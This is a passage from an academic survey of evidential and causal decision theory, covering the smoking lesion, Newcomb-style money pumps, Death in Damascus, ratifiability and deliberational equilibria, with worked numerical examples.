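- not smoking: 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2

So under EDT, it seems you should give up smoking. Under CDT, you use your present credence in cancer, c, to evaluate both acts. Smoking is worth −9c + (1 − c) = 1 − 10c and not smoking is worth −10c, so smoking is better by 1 whatever c is.

The causal theorist objects to EDT's advice not to smoke for the same reason Nozick objected to the man who chose baseball over graduate school. Not smoking would make you more optimistic about your health without improving it. EDT gives the same advice whether smoking causes cancer or only indicates it, as long as the conditional credences are the same.

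I find this example more persuasive than Newcomb's problem. Few people are tempted to protect themselves from a gene by avoiding evidence that they have it. Many evidentialists share this reaction and deny that EDT recommends abstaining.

### The tickle defence

The gene is supposed to make people smoke by making them want to. The evidentialist replies that you can notice whether you feel a craving, and that this already gives you the evidence about whether you have the gene, so lighting a cigarette adds no further evidence. Philosophers call this the *tickle defence*, after the noticeable urge.

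Suppose that feeling the craving raises your credence in cancer to 0.8. That credence is the same whether you suppose that you smoke or that you don't. Smoking is worth −7, as before, but not smoking is worth 0.8 × (−10) = −8. If you feel no craving and your credence is 0.2, smoking is worth −1 and not smoking is worth −2. EDT recommends smoking in both cases, by the same margin as CDT.

The craving *screens off* the act from the disease. In general, C screens off S from E if P(E | C & S) = P(E | C), so once you know C, learning S doesn't change the probability of E. Ellery Eells developed this defence of EDT in the early 1980s, and Jeffrey, Terry Horgan and Price made similar proposals. Eells applied it to Newcomb's problem too. If your beliefs and desires caused both your choice and the prediction, and you know what they are, your choice gives you no further evidence about the prediction,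 so EDT recommends taking both boxes. In Jeffrey's version, you take into account what you have decided to do, and the idea of a ratifiable act comes from this.

If the defence works, EDT gives the causal answer without needing the concept of a cause. But it works only if you know your own motives and the common cause influences your choice only through them. Lewis, and later John Pollock, objected that some people don't know what they believe and want, and that decision theory should advise them as well. Someone who can't tell whether she has the craving must still use the original figures of −7 and −2. *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, an online essay, describes an artificial case in which agents use their utility functions to calculate what to do, but can learn what those functions are only from their own acts. An evidentialist agent may then avoid an act so as not to find out what it wants.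 The essay admits that this is a bad design, but treats it as a realistic extrapolation from current AI systems and a reasonable model of how little people know about their own values.

Paul Horwich raised a different problem. You might know exactly what you believe and want, but not how your beliefs and desires produce a choice. You may doubt, for instance, that you really maximise expected utility. If the predictor knows how you make decisions and you don't, you can learn something from your choice that you couldn't learn by introspection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eells responded by adding the process of deliberation to the model. Howard Sobel replied that even this does not make the two theories agree in every case where an act is evidence about the state. He also thought that when EDT's advice is right, it is right for the wrong reason. The smoker should smoke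 because smoking does her no harm, which was already true before she noticed her craving.

Simon Huttegger's 2023 paper continues the dynamic approach, using models of deliberation like those Skyrms published in 1990. In these models, you begin with some inclination towards each act and work out how good each one looks. You then lean further towards the better one, treat this change as new evidence, and calculate again. As you deliberate, you can therefore learn about the same tendencies that the predictor used. Huttegger shows how this can bring EDT and CDT into agreement in Newcomb's problem. He acknowledges that some cases do not meet his assumptions, and that the theories may still disagree if the predictor knows more about your decision-making than you do. This limit matters because many people imagine such a predictor when they first hear the problem.

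### When it is best to leave things alone

The tickle defence works by finding the right fact to hold fixed, such as a craving. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, argues that this strategy can't deal with some very ordinary decisions. Your computer usually works but sometimes freezes. There is no repair shop nearby and you know nothing about computers. You should leave it alone, and you can see this without knowing any exact probabilities, because two things are true:

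- Leaving it alone won't change how likely it is to work.
- Trying to repair it will make it less likely to work.

Vassend claims that EDT can't accept both. In EDT, the natural way to say that an act makes no difference is that your credence given the act equals your unconditional credence. But your unconditional credence that the computer will work is an average of your credences given each thing you might do, so if tinkering would lower it, leaving the computer alone must raise it. Suppose the computer has a 2/3 chance of lasting the week if you leave it alone and a 1/3 chance if you tinker, and you are 90% sure that you will leave it alone. Your overall credence is 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.63, which is lower than 2/3.

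Vassend's proof requires only that your other credences be compatible with some way of assigning credences to your own acts, even if you have none. For example, no assignment is compatible with being 20% confident of passing a test given that you study, 20% confident given that you don't, and 90% confident overall. But the proof also requires the assignment to give tinkering a probability above zero, which he doesn't mention. If you are certain that you will leave the computer alone, the average is 2/3, and both claims can be true. The argument therefore applies only to someone who has not completely ruled out tinkering, though this includes most people who are still deciding.

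Vassend's causal theorist uses interventions to evaluate acts. Vassend imagines a system in which one part normally adjusts itself to match a hidden condition, and the system works only when they match. If the condition has two equally likely settings and the part matches it nine times out of ten, forcing the part into either position breaks its connection with the condition and lowers the chance of success from 0.9 to 0.5. If you do nothing, the connection remains and the chance stays at 0.9. Your act and the result have no common cause, so the evidentialist has nothing like a craving to hold fixed.

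An evidentialist can reply that EDT still tells the agent to leave the computer alone, because 2/3 is greater than 1/3. Vassend answers that a theory of rational choice should explain how she reaches that verdict, and that she can't simply set her unconditional credence to match the computer's past record. She also can't pick whatever conditional credences she likes. Otherwise she could set her credence in cancer given smoking equal to the causal probability, and the two theories would no longer differ.

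But she doesn't have to cheat this way. If nobody tinkered with the computer in the past, its record is good evidence of how it behaves when nobody tinkers with it. So she can set her credence conditional on leaving it alone at 2/3, and her unconditional credence a little lower. She still lacks a credence about the computer that takes no account of what she might do to it. Vassend's version of CDT provides one because it describes the system first and adds her act afterwards, whereas Lewis's version starts from a single set of credences that already covers her acts.

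## If its followers end up poorer, is the theory wrong?

People who follow CDT usually leave Newcomb's problem with $1,000, and people who follow EDT usually leave with a million. One-boxers have made an argument out of this, which goes by the taunt "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" If the predictor is right 99% of the time, it runs as follows:

1. People who take one box leave with $990,000 on average. People who take both leave with $11,000.
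2. You know this before you choose.
3. If money is all you want, you should choose the option that you know makes people richer on average.
4. So you should take one box.

The first two premises follow from the description of the problem, so the dispute is about the third. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), points out that if "richer on average" just means a higher expected return, the premise merely restates EDT. He thinks one-boxers do better to argue that the best explanation of their greater wealth is that they choose well.

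### The boxes were already different

Causal theorists attribute the difference in wealth to the options each person had. A one-boxer who gets $1,000,000 could have had $1,001,000 by taking both boxes, while a two-boxer who gets $1,000 would have got nothing by taking only one. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), says that two-boxers never had any choice about whether to have a million, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He quotes Gibbard and Harper's moral that if someone is very good at predicting irrational behaviour and rewards it richly, irrational people will be rich.

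Wells makes the same point with a variant in which an observer fills the opaque box only for people with blue eyes. Suppose blue-eyed people usually take one box and everyone else usually takes both. The one-boxers will be far richer, but everyone should take both boxes, since they know their own eye colour and can't change it. Wells thinks that if Newcomb's predictor scans brains for a feature that one-boxers tend to have, that feature plays the same part as the blue eyes.

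Lewis hoped to show that one-boxers must accept Gibbard and Harper's moral too, whatever they take rationality to be, but he couldn't, and he called the result a standoff. If a predictor promises a million to anyone who makes the choice EDT condemns, and you believe the promise, then making that choice is excellent news and EDT now recommends it. A predictor therefore can't reward people for defying EDT unless the reward comes as a surprise. Two-boxers, by contrast, know in advance that the million goes with the choice they consider irrational.

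The causal reply would be less convincing if it cut every link between choosing well and doing well. Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality* (2020), suggests that choosing well is linked to the wealth you create rather than the wealth you end up with. A one-boxer should expect a long run of games in which the million is there 99% of the time. She averages $990,000, but someone who took both boxes in those games would average $991,000. A two-boxer should expect a long run in which the million is there 1% of the time. He averages $11,000, but would have averaged only $10,000 by taking one box. In both series, taking both boxes creates an extra $1,000 per game.

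### Which people should we compare?

Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, accepts that two-boxing is best given what is already in the box. According to Schwarz's *Why ain'cha rich?*, Ahmed says in his 2014 book that this is beside the point. In his view, causal theorists merely have an intuition that it matters how things would be if you acted otherwise, and people who consider this consistently do worse.

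In a later essay, Ahmed grants that a fair comparison needs equal opportunities but disputes what an opportunity is. On the causal account, you have an opportunity to get a prize if you get it by acting as you do, or would have had a real chance of getting it by acting differently. Ahmed proposes that you have an opportunity if your confidence of getting the prize varies with what you intend to do. By that standard, everyone who faces Newcomb's problem has the same opportunities, and one-boxers make better use of them. Jack Spencer, in his review of the volume containing the essay, objects that you could then improve people's opportunities by deluding them. Convincing a poor person that hard work will make her rich doesn't give her an opportunity to become rich if that is impossible.

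Spencer's objection to the word "opportunity" is a good one, but Ahmed could drop the word and still insist on comparing people who have the same information when they choose. Schwarz, who would take both boxes, instead compares people who face the same facts outside their control. He admits that he can't justify this without assuming CDT, and says Ahmed can't justify his grouping without assuming EDT. So he thinks arguments from riches always beg the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a 2018 paper by Adam Bales among the works that reject the argument against two-boxing.

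### A game that makes evidentialists poorer

Wells thinks the argument from riches can succeed if everyone really has the same opportunities, and that it then counts against EDT. In his example, a fair coin determines whether a box holds a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. You can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Paying gets you nothing extra, so you should obviously take it for free, which earns you $1,000 on average.

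After the coin toss, a predictor forecasts whether you will pay for the box, then sets a light:

- If the box holds the cheque and the forecast is that you will take it for free, the light is on.
- If the box holds the bill and the forecast is that you will pay, the light is off.
- Otherwise, the predictor tosses another coin to set the light.

You may look at the light before you decide about the box, or pay a fee of $2,000 to decide without looking. Assume for simplicity that the predictor never errs. If you see that the light is on and you pay for the box, it must hold the cheque. If you take it for free, there is a 1/3 chance that it holds the bill. The evidential expected values are:

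| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $3,000 for the box | $3,000 | −$3,667 |
| Take it for free | $2,667 | −$4,000 |

An evidentialist who looks will therefore pay for the box whatever she sees, and lose $2,000 a game on average. She can work this out before looking, when she would much rather take the box for free. So she pays the $2,000 fee to avoid seeing the light, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 a game on average. A causal theorist, whose box is filled by the same fair coin, looks at the light, takes the box for free, and gains $1,000 a game on average.

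An evidentialist could answer, as Ahmed does, that among people who have seen that the light is on, those who pay for the box do better on average than those who take it for free, and that the same is true when the light is off. But this doesn't explain why the evidentialist has to spend $2,000 to protect herself from her own later choice. She might blame her inability to bind herself in advance to taking the box for free. Wells replies that the causal theorist can't bind herself either, so this inability can't explain why one does worse than the other.

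### Acts, dispositions and commitments

Binding yourself also matters in Newcomb's problem. Under CDT, it can be rational to be disposed to take one box, or to sign a contract that forces you to, even though the act of taking one box is irrational, because the disposition, the contract and the act have different effects.

Suppose the predictor will scan your brain tomorrow. If you commit yourself today to taking one box, the scan will probably detect this and the predictor will probably put the million in the box, so you expect to get $990,000. Without the commitment, you expect to take both boxes and get $11,000. As a causal theorist, you should therefore be willing to pay up to $979,000 to commit yourself. Once the scan is over, a commitment can no longer influence the prediction. You should then pay nothing to make one, and if you have already made one, you should pay up to $1,000 to get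 out of it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this partly reconciles the two sides. A causal theorist can admit that a fully rational person would have prepared by becoming disposed to take only one box. Someone who didn't prepare may have made a mistake, but taking both boxes is still the rational choice in his present situation.

Some philosophers think we should be evaluating dispositions. Spencer reports that Preston Greene's "success-first" approach, applied to dispositions, recommends taking one box even if both are transparent. You would then leave behind $1,000 that you can see, knowing for certain that you were choosing the worse option. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) defends a related view, functional decision theory (FDT), on which you should choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure everywhere it is run.

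An agent that can rewrite itself, such as a computer program, can commit itself without a contract. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) observes that a causal agent would choose to overwrite its source code to avoid using CDT in a problem like Newcomb's, although it would take both boxes if it faced the choice unaltered.

But a causal agent wouldn't replace CDT with EDT. Suppose it rewrites its code on Wednesday. One predictor scanned it on Tuesday and filled a pair of boxes, and another will do the same on Thursday. The new code with the best effects takes one box from the Thursday predictor, because it can influence that prediction. It takes both boxes from the Tuesday predictor, because it can't influence that prediction and taking only one would earn $1,000 less.

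The agent's choice may be equally good evidence about both predictions. Even if the Tuesday predictor foresaw the rewriting, the rewritten agent ignores the correlation between its choice and that prediction, because the correlation arose before the change. To a one-boxer, this dependence on the date seems arbitrary. The causal theorist replies that the date matters because it determines what the rewriting could affect.

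It may still seem embarrassing that a theory of rational choice advises people to stop following it, but EDT has the same problem. Wells notes that if an evidentialist about to play his game with the light could make herself follow CDT, EDT would recommend that she do so.

### Selling boxes to a causal theorist

If everyone has the same opportunities, a causal theorist who does badly can't explain it by saying hers were worse. In Spencer's example, you can take an envelope containing $40 or one of two opaque boxes. If a reliable predictor expected you to take a box, it put $100 in the other one. If it expected you to take the envelope, it flipped a coin to decide which box got the $100. People who take the envelope always get $40, and people who take a box almost always get nothing. Yet a causal theorist who thinks the $100 is equally likely to be in either box values each box at $50, so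 she takes a box instead of the envelope.

In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) use a similar predictor to make a causal theorist pay for a losing bet. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy. The buyer and seller both believe her prediction is 75% likely to be right.

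Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's credences, before he decides, that the seller predicted he would buy nothing, box 1 or box 2. Box 1 contains money unless she predicted that he would buy it, so his credence that it does is p₀ + p₂. For box 2 it is p₀ + p₁. The three credences add up to 1, so these two sums add up to 1 + p₀, which is at least 1. His credence that a box contains money must therefore be at least 1/2 for one or both boxes. By the buyer's causal calculation, buying such a box has an expected gain of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so he should buy a box.

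Whichever box the buyer chooses, there is a 75% chance that the seller predicted his choice and left that box empty. She receives $1 and pays out 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average, so her expected profit is $0.25. The buyer agrees with her as soon as he has paid, because he then takes his own choice into account.

This is a more serious problem for CDT than the original taunt, because the buyer could have kept his dollar, whereas the two-boxer in Newcomb's problem never had the chance to take a million. Every decision theory does badly if someone rewards the followers of a rival theory. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that accepting a losing deal is different, partly because it gives other people a reason to seek out causal theorists and offer them the deal.

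They also describe a version with a guaranteed loss. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer can't commit in advance to refusing the boxes, and he knows that on Tuesday he will buy one and lose $0.25 on average. CDT therefore tells him to pay the $0.20, although he could refuse both offers and lose nothing.

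### Can the causal theorist refuse?

Even a causal theorist who doubts that anyone could predict him so well could lose money, because the seller needs to do only slightly better than guessing. If she were right 55% of the time, she could put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer would still value one of them at least $0.05 above its price, and she would still make an average of $0.055 per sale. Most people are at least this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. A seller with the source code of a deterministic program could predict it perfectly. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) leaves open whether the adversarial offer may nonetheless be impossible to realise.

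Tossing a coin might help the buyer, since the seller can't foresee how it will land. But under CDT, randomising is never strictly better than choosing the better box, so the theory doesn't require him to toss one. The seller can also discourage him by emptying both boxes if she sees him toss a coin.

Another proposal is that on Tuesday the buyer should follow the policy he would have committed to on Monday. He would then refuse to pay the $0.20, because buying nothing on Tuesday is better. This doesn't help with the original offer, which involves no Monday decision. It also has a strange consequence in Newcomb's problem. Suppose you decide on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, the predictor scans you on Friday and you choose your boxes on Saturday. If you must follow the policy you would have adopted before your first decision, you should take one box. Without the peppermint decision,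 your first decision would come after the scan, so you should take both.

A less drastic change is to drop the assumption that the buyer has a single credence for each box. He could consider several probability distributions, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 is, and judge each purchase by the distribution that makes it look worst. He would then buy nothing, but still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. However, he would no longer simply be maximising expected utility.

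Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, denies that CDT tells the buyer to buy a box. The calculation uses the buyer's credences from before he deliberated, but Schwarz thinks an act must have the best expected results at the moment of choice. If the buyer is about to take box 1, he should think it is probably empty and prefer box 2. If he is about to take box 2, he should prefer box 1, and if he is about to take neither, he should think both are probably full and prefer to buy one. No choice is ratifiable, meaning that none still looks best if he is about to make it.

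Schwarz concludes that the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller can't predict which box he will end up choosing, he has an even chance of getting the $3 and an expected profit of $0.50, so he does better than an evidentialist who buys nothing. If she can predict it, even indecision is unstable. Schwarz finds it intuitive that buying nothing is then better than buying a box, but can also understand the view that no option is rationally required or forbidden. On that view, paying the $0.20 on Monday is a sensible precaution for someone who expects to buy a box foolishly on Tuesday. CDT would no longer recommend the losing purchase, but it would give a predictable buyer no advice on avoiding it.

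## What should you do when each choice suggests that the other was better?

A buyer who can't settle on a box is in much the same position as a man in an old story that Gibbard and Harper used in 1978 to illustrate a difficulty for their own theory. The man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo that night, and Death finds him there the next day. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

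In the philosophical version of *Death in Damascus*, the man knows that Death uses an appointment book written weeks ago from highly reliable predictions. He will die if the book lists the city he will be in, and live otherwise. Let living be worth 1 and dying 0, and let m be his credence that the book lists Damascus. Under CDT, the expected value of staying in Damascus is 1 − m and that of going to Aleppo is m, so he should go if m is above 1/2.

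But the more he leans towards Aleppo, the more confident he becomes that the book lists Aleppo. Suppose the predictions are right 90% of the time. Once he decides to go, m is only 0.1, so staying is worth 0.9 and going is worth 0.1. If he therefore decides to stay, m rises to 0.9 and Aleppo looks better again.

To make the idea of a ratifiable act exact, write U(B | A) for the value of act B, calculated with the credences you would have if you were about to do A:

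U(B | A) = Σ P(K | A) × V(B & K).

An option A is ratifiable if U(A | A) is at least as high as U(B | A) for every alternative B. Here U(Aleppo | Aleppo) is 0.1 and U(Damascus | Aleppo) is 0.9. The figures are the same with the cities swapped, so neither city is ratifiable. Newcomb's problem doesn't have this difficulty, because taking both boxes is ratifiable. Paul Weirich and William Harper adapted Jeffrey's idea of ratifiability to CDT in the 1980s.

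The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the man has a ratifiable option if he can decide by tossing a coin that Death can't predict. If he thinks the book is then equally likely to name either city, seeing how the coin lands gives him no reason to change his mind. But he may not have a coin, or Death may know how it will land.

### The psychopath button and the murder lesion

Since the two cities are equally bad, a theory whose recommendation switches between them doesn't seem to recommend the wrong one. *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (Egan 2005; journal version 2007) describes cases in which CDT does seem to recommend the wrong act.

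Paul can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. He would prefer a world without them, but he would much rather live in a world with them than die. He is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Suppose that surviving in a world without psychopaths is worth 10, leaving things as they are is worth 0, and dying is worth −90. If his credence that he is a psychopath is 0.05, CDT values pressing at 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−90) = 5, so he should press. But if his credence that he is a psychopath, on the supposition that he presses, is 0.9, then pressing evaluated with that credence is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−90) = −80.

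In Egan's other case, the murder lesion, you are deciding whether to shoot a man called Alfred. Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, makes Alfred a despot and supplies numbers. Killing him will improve life in your country, but if you shoot and miss, he will make it much worse. Some people have a brain lesion that gives them the nerve to shoot but makes their hands tremble, so they always miss. Everyone else who shoots hits him.

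| | Lesion | No lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot | −30 | 10 |
| Don't shoot | 0 | 0 |

If your credence that you have the lesion is c, shooting is worth 10 − 40c, which is positive only if c is below 1/4. In Joyce's version, 20% of people have the lesion. Of these, 80% can bring themselves to shoot, compared with 10% of everyone else. Your initial credence is therefore 0.2 and shooting is worth 2, so it seems you should shoot. But two-thirds of those who shoot have the lesion, and if your credence is 2/3, shooting is worth about −16.7.

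Egan thinks it is irrational to shoot or to press the button. More generally, he thinks that when you have two options, it is irrational to choose the one you confidently expect to cause the worse outcome. He admits that some people don't share his intuition about the lesion, but reports that nearly everyone shares it about the button. EDT gives the same verdicts in both cases, but Egan still rejects it because he thinks it gives the wrong advice about the gene for smoking. CDT gives the right advice there because it evaluates every act using your present credences, which is also why it seems to go wrong about the button. Egan wishes he had another theory to offer.

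Some of Egan's stranger examples make the point more clearly. Suppose you have a time machine and want to save a document that was lost when the library of Alexandria burned. You could smuggle it out before the fire or try to prevent the fire. You have skilled helpers and plenty of time, so before you decide, you may be confident that you would succeed if you tried to prevent the fire. But you know that the library burned, so if you do try, you will fail. Egan thinks you should smuggle out the document.

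In *Smokers and psychos* (2010), Ahmed argues that these cases don't refute CDT unless Newcomb's problem already does. In 2012 he objected that Egan's analysis makes every option irrational in some other problems. Death in Damascus is a natural example, because whichever city the man chooses, he will confidently expect that choice to cause the worse outcome. Egan's principle therefore needs some restriction, though this doesn't make pressing the button seem any more rational.

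Joyce doubts the intuition itself. People are often too cautious when one option is to leave things as they are, and he suspects that this affects their judgement about Alfred. Suppose instead that Alfred is on his way to murder ten innocent people. Killing him would prevent this, while shooting and missing would lead him to murder them and then make life terrible for everyone else. The differences in utility are the same, but Joyce finds that some people are now less comfortable with not shooting.

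### Thinking before you shoot

Joyce's main reply is that CDT doesn't tell you to shoot straight away. A blackjack player who can look at her face-down card for free could calculate, without looking, that she should ask for another card, but it would be silly to act on that calculation. Joyce says you should act on your present estimates only if they take account of all the free evidence about what your acts would cause. In the murder lesion case, your attraction to shooting is part of that evidence. If you notice that shooting looks best, you should become more confident that you will shoot, and so more confident that you have the lesion.

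Suppose that your credence in the lesion is 0.9 given that you shoot and 0.1 given that you don't, and that these conditional credences stay fixed as you deliberate. If s is your probability of shooting, your credence in the lesion is 0.9s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.1 + 0.8s. The value of shooting is then 10 − 40(0.1 + 0.8s) = 6 − 32s.

| Probability of shooting | Credence in the lesion | Value of shooting |
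|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 2.8 |
| 0.1875 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −10 |
| 1 | 0.90 | −26 |

Below 0.1875, shooting looks better than not shooting, so you lean further towards it; above that, it looks worse, so you lean away. Deliberation has an *equilibrium* at 0.1875, where both acts are worth 0 and you have no reason to lean either way.

Skyrms's 1990 model, in which you keep leaning towards the better-looking act and recalculating, describes how you might get there. An act counts as better if its value is above the average for all the acts, weighted by your current probabilities of doing them. One rule for adjusting those probabilities is

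new P(A) = P(A) × U(A) / average,

with utilities shifted so that the worst outcome is worth 0. In the murder lesion, this means adding 30 to each. If you begin with an even chance of shooting, its value is −10 + 30 = 20, the value of not shooting is 30, and the average is 25. Your probability of shooting therefore falls to 0.5 × 20/25 = 0.4. The next two steps take it to about 0.34 and 0.30, and it continues towards 0.1875.

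A problem with the model is that its result can depend on the probabilities you start with. Suppose the man in Damascus will live only if the book is *right* about where he goes, the predictor never errs, and living in Damascus is worth 10 to him but living in Aleppo only 1. If his probability of staying is d, his credence that the book names Damascus is also d, so staying is worth 10d and going is worth 1 − d. If d starts above 1/11, deliberation takes him towards Damascus. If it starts below 1/11, he ends up in Aleppo, even though he differs from a man who ends up in Damascus only in his initial hunch about what he would do.

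Frank Arntzenius's 2008 theory avoids this result. Gallow, in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* (2024), explains that Arntzenius ranks some equilibria above others and counts an act as rational only if it has some probability in one of the best. On this theory, the man should be certain of staying in Damascus, wherever his deliberation started. But in the murder lesion, the only equilibrium gives some probability to both acts. You can therefore use the theory to work out how confident to be that you will shoot, but not whether to shoot.

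Huttegger's model made EDT and CDT agree in Newcomb's problem. In *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, Khan (2023) extends it to unstable problems and finds that it similarly can't give a resolute answer on one plausible account of what the agent learns about herself.

### What does regret show?

Arntzenius and Joyce agree that deliberation should reach an equilibrium, but disagree about foreseeable regret. Arntzenius holds that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decision. He therefore thinks CDT needs an extra principle requiring deliberation to end in equilibrium. Joyce thinks CDT already requires this, because it tells you to use all the available evidence about what your acts would cause. In his view, once you have done so, you may shoot, refrain or let a coin decide, even if you know you will regret it.

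Joyce grants that foreseeing regret is usually a good reason not to act. If an expert tells you that you will deeply regret eating an extremely hot pepper, you learn something about the pepper that gives you a good reason not to eat it. In the murder lesion, though, you have already taken into account what either choice would indicate. You know that after shooting you would think you probably have the lesion and wish you hadn't shot. But shooting doesn't give you the lesion, and at equilibrium your credence that you have it is only 0.25. Regret about shooting therefore has a 25% chance of being warranted, with a loss of 30, while regret about refraining has a 75% chance, with a loss of 10. Since 0.25 × 30 = 0.75 × 10, the two considerations balance exactly.

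This explains why regret needn't determine what we should choose, but Joyce's view still permits some very odd choices. Suppose that almost everyone who shoots has the lesion and almost no one else does. Anyone who decides to shoot can then be practically certain of missing. Joyce still says that shooting is permissible, because almost all of those who refrain would have killed Alfred if they had shot. If we feel otherwise, he suspects that we have stopped thinking of the agent as free to choose and are imagining that the lesion determines what she does.

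Gallow objects more generally to theories whose advice changes as you make up your mind. If a theory withdraws its permission for an act as soon as you use that permission, he thinks it never really permitted the act. Joyce can answer that you have to choose using the evidence you have before deciding, not the evidence you will have afterwards. But if you know in advance what the later evidence will be, it is hard to see why you should disregard Gallow's objection. Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood object to both Joyce and Arntzenius that deliberation should settle on an option, which it doesn't do on either account in the murder lesion case.

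### Choosing the act that fails by less

If neither act is ratifiable, one may still come closer than the other. Gallow proposed measuring this in 2020, and David Barnett proposed something similar in 2022. When there are two options, A's *degree of ratifiability* is

U(A | A) − U(B | A).

This is how much better or worse A looks than B if you are about to do A. You should choose the act with the higher degree. With the figures of 0.9 and 0.1, shooting Alfred has a degree of −26 − 0 = −26 and refraining has a degree of 0 − 6 = −6. You would regret either choice, but you would regret refraining less, so you shouldn't shoot. The two cities in Death in Damascus tie at −0.8. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes has a degree of 1,000 and taking one has a degree of −1,000. The theory therefore gives the same answer as CDT about the boxes and the same answer as Egan about Alfred, and its answers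 don't change as you deliberate.

Wedgwood's rule, from 2013, compares each act with a benchmark, which for each state is the average of what the available acts would be worth in that state. An act's score is the sum of its differences from the benchmark, each weighted by your credence in the state given that act. If you have the lesion, the benchmark is −15, and if you don't, it is 5. Shooting scores 0.9 × (−15) + 0.1 × 5 = −13, and refraining scores 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × (−5) = −3. When there are two options, these scores are always half the degrees of ratifiability, so the theories agree.

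With three options, the benchmark can make the rational choice depend on an option you would never take. Suppose you could also throw a grenade, which is worth −100 if you have the lesion and −1 if you don't. You would never throw it, because doing nothing is better in both states. But including it lowers the average to about −43 if you have the lesion and to 3 if you don't. Shooting now scores about 12.7 and refraining about 1.6, so adding the grenade has made it rational to shoot. Wedgwood can leave such options out of the average, but he then needs a separate test for which ones to leave out.

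Graded ratifiability has a difficulty even with two options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Spencer argued in 2023 that it sometimes forbids an act that the agent is going to do and that has better prospects than any alternative. In the friendly version of the appointment book, for example, if the man goes to Aleppo, he will live, and he knows that he would have died in Damascus. Going to Aleppo therefore has a degree of 1. Staying in Damascus has a degree of 10, so the theory forbids him to go to Aleppo even when he is certain that he is going there and that nothing else would save his life.

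Gallow accepts that any theory of this kind has a further drawback. Suppose someone offers you a bet that the world will end tonight. If it does end, no money will change hands, so you should be able to consider only whether the bet is good if the world survives. This is an instance of the *sure thing principle*. If your choice doesn't influence whether an event happens, and two acts are equally rational supposing it doesn't happen, you can compare them just by supposing that it does.

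Ordinary CDT satisfies the principle. Gallow proves that no theory can satisfy it if its ranking of your options depends only on what each act is worth in each state and how likely each state is given each act. He makes two modest assumptions. The first is that you should never choose an option that is certain to give you less than some fixed amount when every other option is certain to give you more. The second is that if you are risk-neutral, you should treat an expected amount like a known one. Gallow counts Wedgwood's theory, Barnett's and his own among the theories that cannot satisfy the principle. He concludes that we must give up either stability or the principle.

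### Dicing with Death

In the murder lesion, deliberation at least makes refraining permissible. Ahmed's "Dicing with Death" (2014) describes a problem in which deliberation doesn't help. The man in Damascus can pay a small fee for a random device to choose his city, and Death can't predict what the device will choose. Suppose living is worth 100 to him and the fee is 10. Paying gives him an even chance of surviving, so it is worth 50 − 10 = 40. Without the device, going to Damascus is worth 100(1 − m) and going to Aleppo is worth 100m, where m is his probability that Death is in Damascus. One of these is always at least 50, so paying is never the best option under CDT.

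If Death's predictions are very reliable, almost everyone who refuses the device dies, and half of those who use it live. Deliberating to an equilibrium doesn't change CDT's advice, because each city is still worth 50 when m is 0.5. When the man evaluates either city causally, he thinks there is a 50% chance that it is the wrong choice, yet he is nearly certain that he will die in whichever city he chooses. Benjamin Levinstein and Nate Soares, in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), argue that this case shows that Lewis's dependency hypotheses leave something out, and they argue for FDT instead.

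In *Why Take Both Boxes?* (2019), Spencer and Wells replace the threat of death with money in a problem they call the Frustrater. It is the same as Spencer's choice between a $40 envelope and two opaque boxes, except that if the predictor expects you to take the envelope, they put $50 in each box instead of tossing a coin to decide which box gets $100. Under CDT, you should still take a box, but Spencer and Wells think you should take the envelope. They also reject the causal dominance principle behind the usual argument for two-boxing. They still recommend two-boxing, because they think rational choice should aim at what is actually best when an agent can be guided by it.

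A causal theorist could take the envelope because she dislikes risk. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, points out that CDT recommends a box only if she is neutral about risk. If risk aversion is rational, she can take the $40, and if it isn't, she can dismiss the intuition favouring the envelope as irrational. But most people find the envelope no less attractive if the boxes hold $200 instead of $100, because anyone who takes a box still gets almost nothing. Risk aversion alone would have to be much stronger to explain this preference, since one of the boxes is now worth at least $100 on average.

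### Can you take the envelope and both boxes?

Many people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem would also like to take the envelope in the Frustrater. Borchert and Spencer, in *Newcomb, Frustrated* (2024), combine the two problems to show how difficult it is to justify both choices. You can take box A, box B or the envelope, or pay $20 for the same envelope. One predictor divides $200 between the boxes in the usual frustrating way. If another predictor foresaw that you would pay for the envelope, that predictor added $40 to the envelope and to each box. Suppose that neither ever errs. Your winnings in dollars are:

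| | Predicted: A | Predicted: B | Predicted: free envelope | Predicted: pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | 0 | 200 | 100 | 140 |
| Take B | 200 | 0 | 100 | 140 |
| Take envelope | 40 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Pay for envelope | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |

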